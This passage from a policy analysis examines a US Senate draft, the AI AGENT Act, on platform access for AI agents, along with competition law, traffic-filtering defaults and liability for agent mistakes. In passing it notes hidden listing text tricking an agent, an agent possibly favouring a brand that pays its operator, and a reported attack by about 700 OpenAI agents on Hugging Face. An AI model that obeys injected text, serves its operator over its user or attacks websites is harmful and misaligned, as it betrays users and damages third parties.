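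4. **Non-discrimination.** The platform provides an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If its own agent has a connection to the platform, competing agents must get an equivalent one.
5. **Fees.** The platform may charge for heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. It must publish its fees, and operators may ask the FTC to review them.
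6. **Denials.** A platform that refuses an agent under its security or privacy standards must explain the refusal to the operator and report it to the FTC, which publishes the report without sensitive details.
7. **Time to cure.** The operator then has 14 days to meet the standards, during which the platform may keep the agent out. The draft puts this number in square brackets, which mark it as provisional.
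8. **Appeal.** The operator may appeal, and the FTC may restore access if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted".
9. **Deregistration.** The FTC can remove an operator from the register if the operator or one of its agents breaches the duties in the Act.

The scheme fits the three-part test well in places. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, also from Senator Mark Warner's office, explains that the fees and usage limits are meant for agents that check a price thousands of times an hour. These measures are a proportionate response to server load. Platforms must also file their security standards publicly, which makes it harder for them to refuse a rival and invent a reason afterward.

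The draft's provisions on appeals are weaker. They set no deadline for the FTC's decision, so an operator refused in November could miss the whole holiday season even if it won. The duties to report, explain and allow time for repairs apply only to refusals under the security and privacy standards. A separate clause lets a platform exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity" without any of those duties. A platform that wanted to avoid scrutiny could accuse an agent of fraud, leaving the operator to use the general complaint procedure.

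Registration may let in bad operators and discourage harmless ones. The FTC or a certifier has 180 days to evaluate a registration, but the draft seems to let an operator start work before the evaluation is finished if it has declared its compliance. A fraudulent company might operate for months before anyone checked it. The draft also counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as an operator, so a hobbyist would have to register with a federal agency before her own software could use the interface.

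The certifiers could also have a conflict of interest. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single operator or platform, but it would allow one funded entirely by fees from ten operators. Such a certifier would still have a reason to keep its customers happy.

The fee rule lets platforms charge for the cost of providing access, but that cost does not obviously include lost advertising income. A large shop can tolerate this because it still makes money from the sale. A free service that depends on advertising would lose income with every agent visit and might not be able to recover it through the fee.

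The draft Act does not mention spaces reserved for people. A user could send an agent to manage her posts on any large social network. The network could argue that a group's rule against AI-written posts binds every user equally, so her agent has no right to break it. The Act should settle explicitly whether such rules apply to agents, because support groups meet on large networks as well as on small websites.

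### Criticisms of the Act

The bill assumes that agents will enter through a separate "door", as Davis Wright Tremaine put it, so it does not cover agents in the user's own browser, the design that the August ruling favours. Platforms would probably argue that operators who can use a separate interface have no excuse for using the one meant for customers. Operators would answer that nothing in the bill requires them to stop. Cautious companies could end up using the well-regulated interface while other operators continue to disguise their agents and platforms continue trying to detect them.

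US telephone regulation shows that a company required to open its network can still make access inconvenient. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the bill to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network. AT&T then required customers to connect those devices through a protective unit that it supplied. The FCC partly solved this problem in the 1970s by replacing that requirement with a register of safe devices.

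Goodman's main criticism is that the technology the bill requires does not yet exist. The bill would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to stop an agent at once, and better security and privacy controls than are available today. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. Goodman does not think these problems rule out the bill, because a law can push companies to develop the technology if a capable institution enforces it.

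Part of this criticism rests on a stricter requirement than the draft contains. The draft requires "real-time records of actions", which software around the model can produce without access to the model's reasons. Delegation tokens also make revocation feasible. The duty of loyalty is much harder to verify. If an agent picks a more expensive machine, it may have misjudged what the customer wanted or favoured a brand that pays its operator. Goodman notes that outsiders may struggle to tell the difference, and a list of actions would not help them much.

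The draft's timetable makes the technical problem worse. Platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days after the Act passes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, would have 180 days to identify the standards those interfaces should use. Some platforms would therefore have to change their interfaces two months after building them.

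Rinehart argued in February, before Warner published the draft, that governments should not mandate access or favour a protocol while companies are still experimenting. Rinehart observed that most retailers were not following eBay's outright ban, though Amazon has since blocked Muse. The argument is stronger against fixing technical details early than against a duty to explain refusals, which would work with any protocol and would show whether companies were experimenting or merely shutting out competitors.

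Goodman also doubts whether the FTC can be a neutral gatekeeper. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An administration that disliked an operator might press the FTC to deregister it, which would cut the operator off from the official interface of every large platform. Judicial review would help, but a small operator could run out of money while waiting for it.

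### Competition law as an alternative

A competition authority could act against a dominant platform without creating a register or a new interface. But US law gives companies wide freedom to refuse to deal with rivals. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share its local network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor sued, alleging that Verizon had filled competitors' orders badly to keep its own customers. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct did not violate antitrust law.

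The Court was cautious about forced sharing because it can reduce the incentive to invest, requires judges to set prices and terms without the expertise to do so, and can help competitors collude. It recognised a narrow exception from an earlier case, in which a ski company had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. That exception would be hard to use here because Amazon never had such an arrangement with Perplexity and had asked it to stop.

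*Trinko* also bears on Warner's bill. The Court thought antitrust law added less where a regulator already supervised access. The bill has a clause leaving antitrust law unchanged, but the telecommunications statute in *Trinko* had a similar one, and the Court held that that clause preserved existing claims without creating new ones. An operator that loses an appeal to the FTC should therefore not expect an antitrust court to grant it relief.

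Congress could change the rule for the largest companies by passing the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in June. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices*, it would bar the largest platforms from discriminatory conduct that harms competition, while preserving protections for safety and privacy. Such a law would address a platform that admits its own agent and excludes its rivals'. It would do less about a platform that excludes every agent, because that platform treats all agents alike.

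European competition law is more demanding. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it developed for other companies to use, even if an app could survive without that access. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. The ruling helps an operator most when a shop has opened an interface to some agents but not others, and less when the shop's website has only ever served people.

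Rinehart reported in February that the European Commission had opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over changes to WhatsApp's policies that restrict other companies' AI chatbots. Because Meta offers an AI assistant inside WhatsApp, the dispute resembles the problem of a platform protecting its own agent. But a chatbot that people choose to message is a separate service, whereas an agent that reads a user's messages acts in that user's place. Even a decision entirely against Meta would therefore not settle whether WhatsApp must admit agents that act for its users.

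The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which requires designated "gatekeepers" to make some of their services work with other companies' products, without anyone having to prove an abuse. Goodman regards it as the model for Warner's bill but warns that its interoperability rules have been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

Competition law works best as a fallback. A case can take years, and the law protects competition between companies rather than any particular user. It would not help a blind customer whose agent is blocked by a medium-sized shop. But a competition authority can examine a company's internal documents and find out whether a security concern was genuine, which neither the customer nor the operator can do.

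### Default settings that decide for thousands of sites

Many site owners never decide whether to admit agents, because a company that filters their traffic has chosen a setting for them. According to Pattison and colleagues, existing rules leave both these companies and platforms with practically unlimited discretion to block agents. Cloudflare, one such company, also offers any site Turnstile, a free tool that checks whether visitors are human.

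In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, though owners could change the setting. A similar default for users' agents would raise a harder question, because a customer of the site would be waiting for the agent to finish its task.

Suppose a filtering company serves 100,000 small shops and one owner in ten changes the default. The company then decides for the other 90,000 shops, most of whose owners never thought about it. No single shop has much power over a customer, since she can go to another. But if 90,000 shops refuse her agent on the same day, she has far fewer alternatives.

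An "admit" default would also decide for site owners who had not thought about it, and some would have higher server bills or more fraud. The fairest setting is probably in between. A filtering company could distinguish training crawlers from agents that act for users, let identified agents read public pages at a modest rate, and ask the owner before allowing agents to place orders. It could also show owners how many apparent customers it had turned away, so they could judge whether the setting suited them.

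The AI AGENT Act would do little about this problem. The small shops fall below its threshold of 50 million customers, and a company that sells filtering to websites is probably not a "consumer-facing" provider under the draft. Yet a filtering company's decision about one operator can have wider effects than Amazon's. When it blocks an operator across all its customers' sites, it should provide at least what the draft would require of large platforms: reasons, a chance to fix the problem, and an appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

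### Who pays when an agent does harm

Sanctions stop an agent from causing more damage, but they do not compensate anyone for the damage already done. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the AI AGENT Act would not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and operators either when a properly identified agent acts without authority. They give the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected.

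A sensible starting point is that whoever could most easily have prevented the loss should pay for it. The table applies this to several cases.

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who should pay first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a 62-centimetre machine for a 60-centimetre space | The operator, by having software check the width | The operator, for the cost of returning it |
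| The agent books an unexpectedly expensive hotel | The operator, by asking before it spent an unusual amount | The operator, unless the user had told it not to ask |
| The agent orders two machines with a token that allows one | The shop, by reading the token | The shop |
| Hidden text in a seller's listing tricks the agent | The seller | The seller, or the operator and the marketplace together if nobody can find the seller |
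| An operator's agents overload a website | The operator | The operator |
| An agent publishes a bystander's address | The operator | The operator |

The operator appears so often because it designs the agent, sees its mistakes across many users and can spread the cost among them. Making the operator pay also gives it a reason to add the missing check. But the operator should not insure users against their own decisions. For example, a customer who asks for a red washing machine and regrets the colour has no claim against anyone.

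The shop should be able to rely on an order that looks normal, such as the one for the 62-centimetre machine. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though they may have to pay to send the goods back. Returning a washing machine can be expensive, and the operator should cover that cost.

Payment rules may not protect the customer. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But a charge is not unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives her agent her card to buy one machine has arguably given it apparent authority, so if it buys two, her bank might refuse to refund the second. Davis Wright Tremaine considers existing payment rules only a partial guide because they do not fully fit software that acts on its own.

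Warner's draft requires an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and an operator cannot use its terms of service to avoid that duty. But the FTC enforces the duty, and the draft does not expressly let a user sue for the cost of a returned machine. The draft also sets up a group of federal agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes. The group's task leaves out harm to consumers and bystanders, and does not include recommending who should compensate whom.

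Bystanders have the strongest claim to compensation because they never chose the agent, agreed to its terms or stood to gain from its work. They are also the least able to prove what went wrong, since the records belong to the operator. If an operator cannot produce a log of what its agent did, a court could presume that the agent caused the harm. If a small operator could not afford to pay damages, compulsory insurance would protect bystanders better than a right to sue.

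Some agents cause harm without acting for any user. About 700 of OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation described by Davis Wright Tremaine. Because no customer had instructed them, the company that ran them should bear the whole loss. Senator Josh Hawley called for new rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September and is preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House. Liability for attacks would cover the clearest cases, but most people are more likely to need a rule for faulty purchases, such as a washing machine that does not fit.
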